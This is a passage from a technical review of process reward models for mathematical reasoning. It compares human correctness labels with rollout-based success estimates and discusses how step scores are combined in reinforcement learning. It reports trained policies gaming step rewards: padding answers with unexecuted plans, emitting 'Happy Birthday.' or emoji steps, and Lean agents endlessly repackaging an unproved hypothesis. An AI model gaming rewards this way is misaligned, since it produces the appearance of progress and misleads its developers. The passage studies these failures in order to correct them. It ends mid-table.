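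This is evidence about two models, and agreement between them would not prove that either was right. Kim and colleagues also checked 50 full sequences themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. But they report only the overall figure, and thoughts made up 0.5% of the steps in the training data, so people and models could disagree about most thoughts without changing that figure much.

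### What praise means to a learner

Even if a trainer predicts perfectly how useful an action will be, the learner still has to interpret the trainer's feedback. When a person calls an action good, the learner could treat this as a reward to accumulate, as an estimate of the action's long-run value, or as a sign that the action was better than what the learner usually does. These interpretations can lead to very different behavior.

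Suppose a trainer wants a dog to walk three squares to a goal, and gives it +10 for each step toward the goal and −5 for each step away. Walking straight there earns 30. But a step forward followed by a step back earns +5 and leaves the dog where it started, so a dog that maximizes its total reward can earn more by going back and forth indefinitely. Each rating is sensible on its own, but together they reward behavior the trainer never meant to encourage. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

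*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier work often found such cycles when learners treated human feedback as reward. It cites Knox's doctoral dissertation and experiments by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), who ask in their title whether teaching with rewards and punishments is "reinforcement or communication". The cycles support the communication view, in which the trainer's +10 is a comment on the step rather than a reward for it.

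In the example, the dog gains reward by going around the loop because the trainer punishes a step back less than they reward a step forward. If each rating were the change in the dog's chance of success, the ratings around the loop would add up to zero. A language model can't go back as the dog does, because its text only gets longer, but it can add another acceptable step that makes no progress toward the answer.

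TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the cycle in another way. The learner learns to predict how a person would rate each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future ratings, so it gains nothing by going around in circles. In the example, stepping forward has the higher rating on every square. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a rating used this way works like an estimate of the action's long-run value under the best possible policy. That value doesn't depend on how the learner currently behaves, so the ratings shouldn't depend on it either.

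There was already some evidence that they do. Ho and colleagues, among others, had noticed that trainers gave less feedback as training went on. Trainers may stop praising what the learner already does reliably, or they may get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each move, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and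 treats. The dog behaved according to its description for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared participants' ratings of the first step.

| Earlier behavior | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the step when it improved on what the dog had done before and to punish it otherwise. All participants rated the same step at the same point in training, so fatigue can't explain the difference. The step also led to the goal equally well each time, so a fixed long-run value can't explain it either.

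The advantage fits the ratings better, but not perfectly. It should be positive after bad behavior and negative after good behavior, as the ratings were. For the alright dog, it should be close to zero because the dog was acting as it always had, but its ratings were the lowest of all, though not significantly lower than the good dog's. The experiment shows that people compare an action with the learner's past behavior, but not that their ratings measure the advantage. The researchers had also told participants how good their dog was, which may have encouraged the comparison. Unlike people labeling a half-finished proof, participants could see a complete map showing where each step led.

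MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, on the idea that feedback resembles the advantage. It uses the standard reinforcement learning update but replaces the advantage with the person's rating f:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, and α sets the size of the change. A rating of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

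If ratings follow the advantage rather than long-run value, the same action can deserve praise at one stage of learning and criticism at another. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the learner nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +0.3 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always takes the best one, the middle action has an advantage of about −0.4 and deserves criticism. A trainer who rates by advantage can therefore lead a learner through intermediate stages, praising a mediocre action at first and discouraging it later.

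MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH converges to a locally best policy if the ratings equal the advantage, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) extends the result to a variant of the method. To give such ratings, a trainer would have to know the learner's policy exactly, but real trainers have to infer it from the learner's behavior.

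In a test on a small wheeled robot, one of the COACH researchers used COACH to teach it five behaviors, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviors but not the two that combined simpler skills, and it tended to forget what it had already learned. In one scenario with TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move toward a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still at first, but it moved after a single reward for staying. TAMER had treated the small reward as a new, lower estimate of how good staying was, whereas in COACH any positive rating strengthens the action. The demonstration used one trainer who knew the method well, so it doesn't show how often ordinary trainers would have this problem.

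*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version of COACH that accepts only ratings of −1, 0 and 1, the same values PRM800K uses for its labels. In COACH, a step that restates the question would get a 0, so it would become no more likely. Lightman and colleagues counted steps labelled 0 as positive when they ranked solutions.

### How long a label stays accurate

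The dog experiment suggests that labels for usefulness can become outdated as the policy improves, whereas labels for validity do not. A label that means "better than this model usually does" can become wrong as soon as the model improves, as the example with three actions shows. A PRM trained on old labels will then keep giving high scores to steps that now hinder the policy's improvement. Developers who want people to judge improvement therefore have to keep collecting labels as the policy changes.

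They also have to show labelers what the policy usually does, because a labeler who sees a single solution can't tell whether its key step was a rare success or something the policy writes every time. Participants in the dog experiment saw examples and two full rounds before the step that mattered. In the first phase of PRM800K, labelers could compare alternative next steps, which gave them some idea of what the model usually wrote, but they couldn't do this in the much larger second phase.

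A labeler who knows the correct answer can tell when a solution gets it wrong and keep looking until they find the mistake. They have less reason to look when the solution gets it right, so an unjustified step may be more likely to pass. They also can't tell from the answer how likely the model was to reach it from any given step.

Expertise affects which errors a labeler finds. Labelers with the skills of the Loughborough undergraduates could catch many slips in calculation but would often approve a line that assumes what it should prove. Mathematicians would reject that line but still disagree about how much a step may leave unexplained. OpenAI screened labelers by their agreement with its own researchers, so it could have selected for the researchers' standards as well as for skill.

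## How often do correctness labels and chances of success disagree?

To measure how often correctness labels and chances of success disagree, researchers need a human label and an estimated chance of success for the same step. Few have collected both. Many more have estimated chances of success to avoid using human labels, since a model can label millions of steps given some computing time. They then used the estimates as correctness labels, and the problems they ran into show how much the two can differ.

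### How rollouts become labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they

1. took the problem and the solution up to and including that step;
2. had a completer write N continuations, each ending in a final answer;
3. counted how many of the N answers, K, matched the answer key;
4. stored either the fraction K/N, called a soft label, or a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeded and 0 if none did.

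If two of three rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.67 and the hard label is 1. The soft label estimates the completer's chance of success after the step. The hard label is meant to show whether the step is correct, on the assumption that a solution that can still reach the answer contains no errors so far. Neither label subtracts the chance of success before the step, so neither estimates the advantage.

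Labeling every step this way takes many rollouts. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number by using binary search to find the first error. They ran rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeeded, they looked for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. They repeated this until one step was left. The search and the reuse of old rollouts together gave them 75 times as many labels for the same computation. The search relies on some rollouts succeeding from every point before the first error and none succeeding after it.

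Both assumptions can fail. Suppose a step is valid, but the problem is hard and a weak completer reaches the correct answer only 5% of the time. All eight rollouts then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the valid step usually gets a hard label of 0. Now suppose a step contains an arithmetic slip, but a stronger completer corrects it and reaches the right answer half the time. At least one of eight rollouts almost certainly succeeds, so the invalid step gets a 1.

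| Step | Chance of success per rollout | Chance of a hard label of 1, 8 rollouts | Same, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, weak completer | 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| Invalid, completer often repairs it | 0.50 | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| Invalid, completer rarely repairs it | 0.01 | 8% | 47% |

More rollouts make the soft label more precise, but they push the hard label toward 1 for any step from which success is possible. Wang and colleagues compared their labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. Hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time with four rollouts and less often with more, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats rollouts as independent draws with a fixed chance of success and concludes that steps with a hard label of 1 are least trustworthy when only a few rollouts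 succeeded.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Rollout labeling treats a right answer as evidence that the steps before it were sound. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected data for *ProcessBench* that show how good this evidence is. They had twelve openly available language models solve problems from four collections, and asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to mark the first error in each solution. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on where the first error was, or agreed that there was none. If the first three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth. They dropped about 30% of solutions over the whole process and kept 3,400.

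Half of the solutions in each collection had the right final answer. Many of those still contained an error.

| Problems | Solutions with the right answer | Of these, with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

These rates come from 2024 models and depend on a broad definition of error. Annotators were asked to count missing justifications and unwarranted assumptions as well as false statements. Experts often disagree about how much a step may leave out, and here the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained after filtering. Still, the rates rose steeply with problem difficulty for every model that Zheng and colleagues tested.

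Less than 1% of solutions had a wrong answer but no step marked as flawed, and the researchers discarded them. A finished solution with only valid steps should end in the right answer, so in these cases either the annotators missed an error or the answer key is wrong. When labels and outcomes disagree in finished solutions, it is therefore almost always because a solution with a flawed step reached the right answer. Valid steps with a low chance of success show up only when someone stops a solution partway and runs rollouts from there.

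ProcessBench is also a test for reward models. A model has to name the first flawed step or declare the solution free of errors. If a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b its accuracy on flawless ones, its score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

so a model that approves everything scores 0.

### Training on each kind of label

Zhang and colleagues, from the same Alibaba team, trained PRMs from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, using different sources of labels. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions, and averaged the best-of-eight scores over seven sets of problems.

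| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (data from Wang and colleagues) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data. But the last three rows rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 from their order on ProcessBench. This would be expected if a PRM learns to recognize successful solutions from rollout labels and valid steps from human labels.

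The best-of-8 part of that pattern is weak. The gap between human labels and the team's own rollout labels is one point, and most of it comes from one problem set, Minerva Math, where the gap is 4.8 points. The average gap on the other six sets is about 0.4 points. None of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers. Majority voting reached 66.2%, and a perfect selector would have reached 74.7%.

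The two training sets also differ in more than the kind of label. PRM800K contains solutions to MATH problems by a GPT-4 model, while the rollout data contain solutions by Qwen models to a much larger pool of problems. A Qwen model also wrote the eight candidates in the best-of-8 test, so the rollout-trained PRM was judging text similar to its training data. That similarity could explain its one-point advantage even if the kind of label made no difference, but it can't explain its 16-point deficit on ProcessBench, where Qwen models also wrote many of the solutions.

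The judge-labeled PRM is a better control because it was trained on the same 860,000 solutions as the rollout-trained PRM, and only the labels differed. The judge-labeled PRM scored 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench and 0.6 points lower on best-of-8. But the judge was a 72-billion-parameter model that scores 61.2 on ProcessBench by itself, so its labels also passed on some of a larger model's skill at finding errors.

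ProcessBench measures agreement with people about where a solution first goes wrong, so even a perfect predictor of success would lose marks where its predictions differed from their judgments. The detailed results are partly consistent with PRMs trained on rollouts losing marks this way. On the easy problems of GSM8K, the PRM trained on the team's own rollouts scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels, but on Omni-MATH it scored 19.8 against 44.3. It also reported errors in 59% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 13% for the human-trained PRM. A model that has learned to predict success should predict a low chance of it after a sound start to a very hard problem. However, the PRM trained on the data from Wang and colleagues accepted 94% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions and located only 7% of the errors in the flawed ones.

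The clearest test uses the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a flawed step, because the two kinds of label should conflict there. The PRM trained on human labels located the flaw in 174 of them, while the one trained on the rollout labels from Wang and colleagues located it in 19. Catching these flaws can't raise a model's best-of-N score and may lower it, since rejecting a flawed solution with a right answer can mean choosing another solution with a wrong one.

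Other teams also found that PRMs trained on rollout labels were slightly better at choosing answers than PRMs trained on human labels. Wang and colleagues reported that their PRM beat one trained on PRM800K at picking from up to 256 solutions to each MATH problem. They attributed this to their training data, which was four times as large and came from models more like the one being tested. Luo and colleagues used PRM scores to weight a vote among 64 Gemini Pro solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Accuracy was 69.4% with their rollout labels, 67.6% with PRM800K (nine fewer problems correct), and 67.2% with an unweighted vote.

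### Combining the scores

For the best-of-8 results above, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues had done. Multiplying suits predictions of correctness but makes no sense for predictions of success. Each prediction of success is already a forecast of the final result based on everything written so far, so multiplying them counts the same doubts repeatedly. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a right solution 0.40, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.95, because the problem looked hard until the third step resolved the main difficulty. It gives the steps of a wrong solution 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.45. The product is 0.11 for the right solution and 0.13 for the wrong one, so multiplying ranks the wrong solution higher. Comparing the last scores, which are based on the most information, ranks the right solution higher, with 0.95 against 0.45.

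Zhang and colleagues found the same in practice. Ranking solutions by the last step's score worked clearly better than using the product or the lowest score for rollout-trained PRMs, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from people or the judge. The product rule therefore probably disadvantaged the rollout-trained PRMs in the table, and their lead on best-of-8 might have been larger under a rule that suited them.

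A process reward model (PRM) works as an outcome reward model if only its score for the last step is used. Several published PRMs had moved toward this behavior even under other scoring rules. In four of those that Zhang and colleagues examined, the final step received the lowest score in a solution more than 40% of the time, so the final answer often decided the ranking.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

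Zhang and colleagues then compared the rollout labels with the judge's labels on their 860,000 solutions and kept the roughly 40% where both located the first error at the same step. A PRM trained on these solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

In a ten-step solution, the two methods can agree on nine steps and still count as disagreeing because they place the error one step apart, so the 40% does not mean that the labels conflict on 60% of steps. Some of the disagreements also come from the judge's mistakes.

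The final PRM used 1.5 million samples filtered from a set of 3 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, beating every row of the table on both tests, as well as majority voting. So a PRM doesn't have to give up one ability to gain the other, at least at this level of performance.

They also varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Requiring one worked best, and results got worse on both tests as they raised the requirement. This may be because a stricter rule marks too many valid steps in hard problems wrong. If a completer has a 20% chance of reaching the right answer from a valid step, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds 83% of the time, but at least four succeed only 6% of the time. Requiring only one success lets through more wrong steps that the completer later repairs, but that did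 less harm in these experiments.

After filtering, hard labels also worked much better than soft ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step should be labeled either correct or incorrect, and that scoring a correct step 0.3 because the rest of the problem is hard makes good and bad steps harder to tell apart. Luo and colleagues had found that soft labels worked better, with PRMs trained on them classifying 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for PRMs trained on hard labels. They had removed questions that were too easy or too hard for their completer, which may have made the soft labels less dependent on difficulty.

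### Both labels on the same steps

The most direct evidence comes from rollouts on solutions that people had already labeled. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, ran them on test solutions from PRM800K, using seven Qwen models as completers. Hard labels matched the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps. Agreement did not rise with the size of the completer. All four math-specialized models, which had at most 7 billion parameters, matched the human labels more often than a general model with 32 billion.

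For each solution in ProcessBench, *SCAN* compared the first step from which all eight rollouts failed with the step annotators had marked. The steps differed for 56.2% of solutions when a Llama model generated the rollouts and for 51.8% when a Qwen model specialized in mathematics did.

| | What they compared | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Hard label and human label of each step | 160 GSM8K steps | 86% |
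| Xie and colleagues | Hard label and human label of each step | PRM800K test solutions | 61–67% |
| *SCAN* | First error according to rollouts and to people | 3,400 ProcessBench solutions | 44–48% |
| Zhang and colleagues | First error according to rollouts and to a judge | 860,000 solutions | about 40% |

Agreement probably falls as problems get harder, judging by the ProcessBench figures on flawed right answers. The downward trend across the rows isn't enough to show this, because the rows measure different things. How to interpret the figures from Xie and colleagues also depends on what share of steps the labelers approved. If they approved half, guessing would match their labels 50% of the time. If they approved 74%, as in the second phase of PRM800K, approving every step would match their labels more often than the rollouts did.

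*SCAN* also compares these disagreements with an estimate of how often the completer solves each question from scratch. When rollouts placed the error too early, the completer was usually bad at the question and failed even from correct opening steps. When they placed it too late, the completer had corrected the mistake and failed only after further mistakes had accumulated. The Qwen completer's late placements were concentrated in questions it nearly always solved. The disagreement therefore depends on how well the completer's ability matches the problem, which is unrelated to whether the step is valid.

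To measure the effect of repairs, Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful rollout and discard the success if the rollout had explicitly corrected the step in question. With one general 7-billion-parameter completer, agreement with human labels rose from 61% to as much as 71%, so explicit repairs accounted for about a quarter of the disagreement in that case. In one of their examples, a solution factors 10,101 into 3, 7 and 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained with all of their corrections gave it 35.8. The ordinary PRM made the opposite mistake on a base-3 subtraction problem, giving only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23.

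Removing the repaired successes raised the PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3 and, in one test, its best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 74.7%. Labels closer to human judgment thus improved the choice of answers, and by more than the one point that separated human and rollout labels in Zhang and colleagues' results. This is another reason not to read much into the reversed order they found.

### Error or a different quantity?

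Whether these disagreements are errors depends on what the label is for. Xie and colleagues hold that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues the solution, so they count a high label on an invalid step as noise. *SCAN* also treats the disagreement as noise, although it acknowledges that a PRM trained on rollouts estimates the completer's potential rather than the step's correctness. Li and colleagues instead define a step's quality as the chance of success from that point, so for them the only noise is the sampling error from using few rollouts. By their definition, if the completer repairs a mistake and reaches the answer half the time, a label of 0.5 is accurate.

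More rollouts reduce sampling error, but they can't make a chance of success match a correctness label, since even infinitely many rollouts would give the repaired slip a score of 0.5. To make the two match, researchers have to change the labels, which can remove information about usefulness. *SCAN*, for example, divides the success rate after a step by the completer's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. It uses these adjusted labels for steps close to the apparent error.

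In the earlier algebra example, suppose the completer's success rate on the whole question is 0.40, the same as just before the four possible steps. The dead end would get 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38. Restating the question would get 0.40/0.40, or 1. The key substitution would get 0.75/0.40, which is capped at 1. The adjustment makes sense for finding errors, because a valid step shouldn't score badly just because the question is hard. But it gives the same score to a step that helps solve the problem and one that only restates it.

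With such adjustments, PRMs trained on rollout labels can find errors as well as those trained on human labels. A PRM trained on about 200,000 *SCAN* samples scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, while one trained on the human-labeled PRM800K scored 56.5. PRMs trained on uncorrected automatic labels can still be poor at finding errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that step-level annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

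### Steps that software has checked

Human mistakes could explain part of the disagreement in all of these comparisons. Formal theorem proving removes that possibility. In Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs, a person or model proves a theorem by entering commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces the current goal with new goals, and Lean accepts it only if proving the new goals would prove the old one. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

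Lean accepts a tactic without checking whether the new goals can be proved. Suppose the goal is to prove that either 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 + 2 = 4. Lean accepts a tactic that chooses the first alternative, because a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 would prove the whole statement. The tactic is valid, but it leaves a goal that nobody can prove, so the chance of success drops to zero unless the prover can go back. Lean also accepts a tactic that records the fact that 2 = 2, which can be repeated any number of times without changing the goal.

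*LLMSTEP* (2023) describes a tool that suggests tactics to Lean users. It uses different colors for tactics that finish the proof, tactics that Lean accepts but that leave goals open, and tactics that cause an error. Tactics in the second group get the same color whether they are decisive steps, repeated facts or dead ends.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gives an example from training in which the reward depended partly on whether Lean accepted each tactic. A model attempted the first problem of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean accepted its first tactics, which introduced the variables, stated an intermediate fact and simplified. The model then called an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic, which failed. The reward penalized only the failed call, although the earlier tactics, while valid, had not brought the proof meaningfully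 closer to its goal.

Agents can produce valid work for a long time without getting closer to a complete proof. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents were translating a hard proof into Lean. One file grew to thousands of lines, and nearly every lemma relied on the same unproved hypothesis. For about 150 rounds, the agents renamed and repackaged that hypothesis without reducing the number of open assumptions. To prevent this, the researchers required each round to add meaningful detail to the proof's breakdown into parts.

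*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) has a similar rule for dividing a theorem into lemmas. Its grading rubric rejects a lemma that fails to make "substantive progress", such as one that restates the whole theorem without simplifying it. The rubric does not reject a lemma for having a short proof, since one call to a powerful library theorem may be exactly what the problem needs. Even with Lean checking validity perfectly, the developers also needed a judgment of progress, which, unlike Lean's result, is open to dispute.

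*LeanProgress* (2025) uses a model to predict how many steps of the proof remain after each suggested tactic. Users see this number next to the suggestion and can use it to choose between tactics that Lean accepts. The number estimates how much of the proof is left rather than the chance of completing it. A prover may be almost certain to finish a routine ten-step calculation, yet unable to finish a proof with two steps left because it can't find the first of them.

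## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for each approved step?

Suppose a policy earns one point for every step that a reader approves. A correct five-step solution earns 5 points, while twenty accurate restatements of the question earn 20. Adding a point for the right answer raises the solution's total only to 6, so the policy learns to restate the question.

The reader in this example makes no mistakes, since every restatement is valid. The problem comes from adding up the points. Reinforcement learning does this by default, crediting each step with its own reward plus all later rewards. Best-of-N selection usually combines step scores in other ways, and the method of combining them matters a great deal when solutions differ in length.

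| | Sum | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.98 | 4.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Twenty steps at 0.98 | 19.60 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Four steps at 0.98 and a hard one at 0.90 | 4.82 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Of these rules, only the sum increases when a solution adds steps that each score 0.98. A PRM can therefore be good at choosing among finished solutions by the product or the lowest of its step scores, and still fail as a training reward when an algorithm sums those scores.

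The other rules remove the reward for length, but they don't reward solving the problem. Suppose the last row is a real solution with one difficult step. Twenty restatements still beat it under the average and the lowest score. They lose under the product, but a single restatement with no further steps scores 0.98 and wins. This flaw rarely shows up in best-of-N, because the candidates come from a policy that wasn't trained on the scores, so nearly all of them attempt the problem.

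### Training on PRM800K scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, ran the closest test of this with human labels. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used its scores to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The PRM was good by the usual standards. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, 62.6% of its choices were right, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. Its ProcessBench score of 57.5 was slightly higher than that of the Alibaba team's PRM trained on the same labels. But it scored only 52.2 on the part of PRMBench that covers redundancy and circular reasoning, close to the 50 expected from guessing.

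With summed scores, the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at the 25th update of the policy. By the 80th update, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. The policy had learned to write about how to approach a problem without solving it. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

One response from training shows how this happens. It has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The PRM gave the planning steps high scores and the wrong steps negative ones. Without the usual comparison with other responses, the summed credit was +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the planning steps, and between −0.17 and −1.24 for the solution steps. The update therefore makes planning more likely and attempts to carry out the plan less likely, and after enough such updates the responses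 contain only planning.

Cheng and colleagues' alternative, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its credit, and every later step receives 0. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, their credits are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led to the worst step, while the later ones can't change the minimum. In practice, the researchers multiply each step's score rᵢ by a weight,

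wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. T is a setting that controls how closely the result approaches the true minimum. When T is small, almost all the weight goes to the lowest score, so another acceptable step earns next to nothing. In the nine-step response, this rule (with T = 1) makes every step less likely, and the first wrong step most of all.

| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
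|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% at training step 80 |
| Right answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus right answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Summing the human-labeled step scores ruined the policy, but using only the lowest score improved it by almost ten points. The policy also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy reached by rewarding right answers alone. However, Cheng and colleagues report the best version saved during each run, and the run that used only the lowest step score later failed too. At training step 270, its reward rose while the share of right answers dropped sharply. They saw the same failure in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

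The combined reward's lead is less secure than it looks from the averages, because almost all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the combined reward reached 82.5% and the other two reached 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three rewards average between 45.3% and 46.0%. However, the combined reward also came first with the two other Qwen models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points. Its clearer benefit is stability, since a small number of true answers kept the policy from drifting into the late failure.

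### Padding and meaningless text

Cheng and colleagues found three ways their policies exploited the rewards. They call the behavior behind the early collapse "only thinking, not solving". In one example, the problem is to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The response lists seven numbered steps, including rewriting the terms with standard identities, converting cotangents to tangents and looking for relationships between the angles. The last step is to add the results "to arrive at the final numerical value", but the response never calculates one.

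A policy can also write everything as a single step. The PRM treats a double line break as the end of a step, and one version of the algorithm subtracted the average step reward of other responses once for every step. Responses with more steps therefore lost more reward, and the policy stopped using double line breaks. In the example, it solved a triangle problem in one long block and got √545 instead of the correct length, 30. The PRM gives this block only one score, which doesn't identify the wrong line. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing what they subtracted and left the PRM unchanged.

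At training step 270, the policy failed in yet another way, answering mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM gave these replies high scores. It scores each step using only the question and the text so far, with no information about whether anything follows. The minimum rule favors such replies because a reply without mathematics can't contain a mathematical mistake.

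Padding, such as the trigonometry plan, is a different problem from replies like these. A careful reader could approve most lines of the plan, so a PRM that predicted approval perfectly would still score them well. A high score for "Happy Birthday" is an error, because labelers following the PRM800K instructions would mark the step negative as inappropriate in its context. More labels or a better model could correct that error, but correcting the reward for padding requires asking a different question or combining the answers differently.

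Checking final answers does not remove padding either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while still rewarding right answers on some problems. For 360 training steps, no correct response was highly repetitive. Then a few long, highly repetitive responses reached the right answer and earned the full reward, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers stopped giving such responses credit for the answer, the policy began to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

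### The same failure without human labels

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already seen a policy exploit summed step scores, as they reported in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward of 5 for a right answer plus the sum of the step scores. The step scores came from a PRM trained on hard rollout labels instead of human ones.

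With the answer reward alone, the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Responses grew longer and contained more short steps, until some steps were a single word or an emoji.

In their example, the task is to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The response begins with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", without doing any of them. The PRM scored these five steps between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later, the response includes steps such as "ready" and "nothing", which the PRM scored 0.12 and 0.13. The whole response earned a total reward of 146.42.

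The low scores near the end show that the PRM detected the nonsense to some extent. But a score of 0.12 is still above zero, and at that rate 42 nonsense steps earn more reward than a right answer. Improving the PRM until it gave nonsense 0.01 would only raise the number of steps needed. The steps at the beginning scored high because "Establish formula" is a sensible thing to do next, even though writing those words doesn't establish a formula.

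Rollout labels have the same problem, because they don't subtract the chance of success before the step. If a completer solves a problem nearly every time, it will usually still solve it after one or more empty steps, so each of those steps gets a label of 1. Summing the scores therefore rewards padding whether they predict approval or success, so the collapse in Cheng and colleagues' experiment is not evidence against human labels in particular.

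Gao and colleagues added useless text to a correct solution to one math problem. They appended steps such as "Step done", repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the final sentence. With summed scores, the first two changes raised the reward far above that of the original solution. Dividing the sum by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, did not reliably fix this, because both rewards were still higher for the padded version when it had enough copies of the final sentence. The average rises when the added steps score above it. For example, adding fifteen steps at 0.98 to the solution with one hard step in the earlier table raises its average from 0.96 to about 0.98.

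### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first, Clip, chooses a threshold η and replaces each score s with

min(s − η, 0).

Clip subtracts the threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to 0. If η is 0.90, a restatement at 0.98 earns 0, a doubtful step at 0.60 earns −0.30, and "nothing" at 0.13 earns −0.77. The policy can no longer increase its reward by adding steps, and bad steps reduce it. Since even an excellent step earns 0, the policy mainly learns to avoid steps the PRM scores low.

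Delta, the other correction, keeps high scores but prevents them from accumulating. It gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets nothing from the PRM because the answer reward covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. For a solution with K steps and scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the rewards are

s₁ − s₂, s₂ − s₃, …, sₖ₋₂ − sₖ₋₁, sₖ₋₁, 0,

where k in the last subscripts stands for K. When the algorithm adds the rewards from some step onward, every later score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the step's own score is left. Here is the calculation for a five-step solution:

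| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Sum from this step onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
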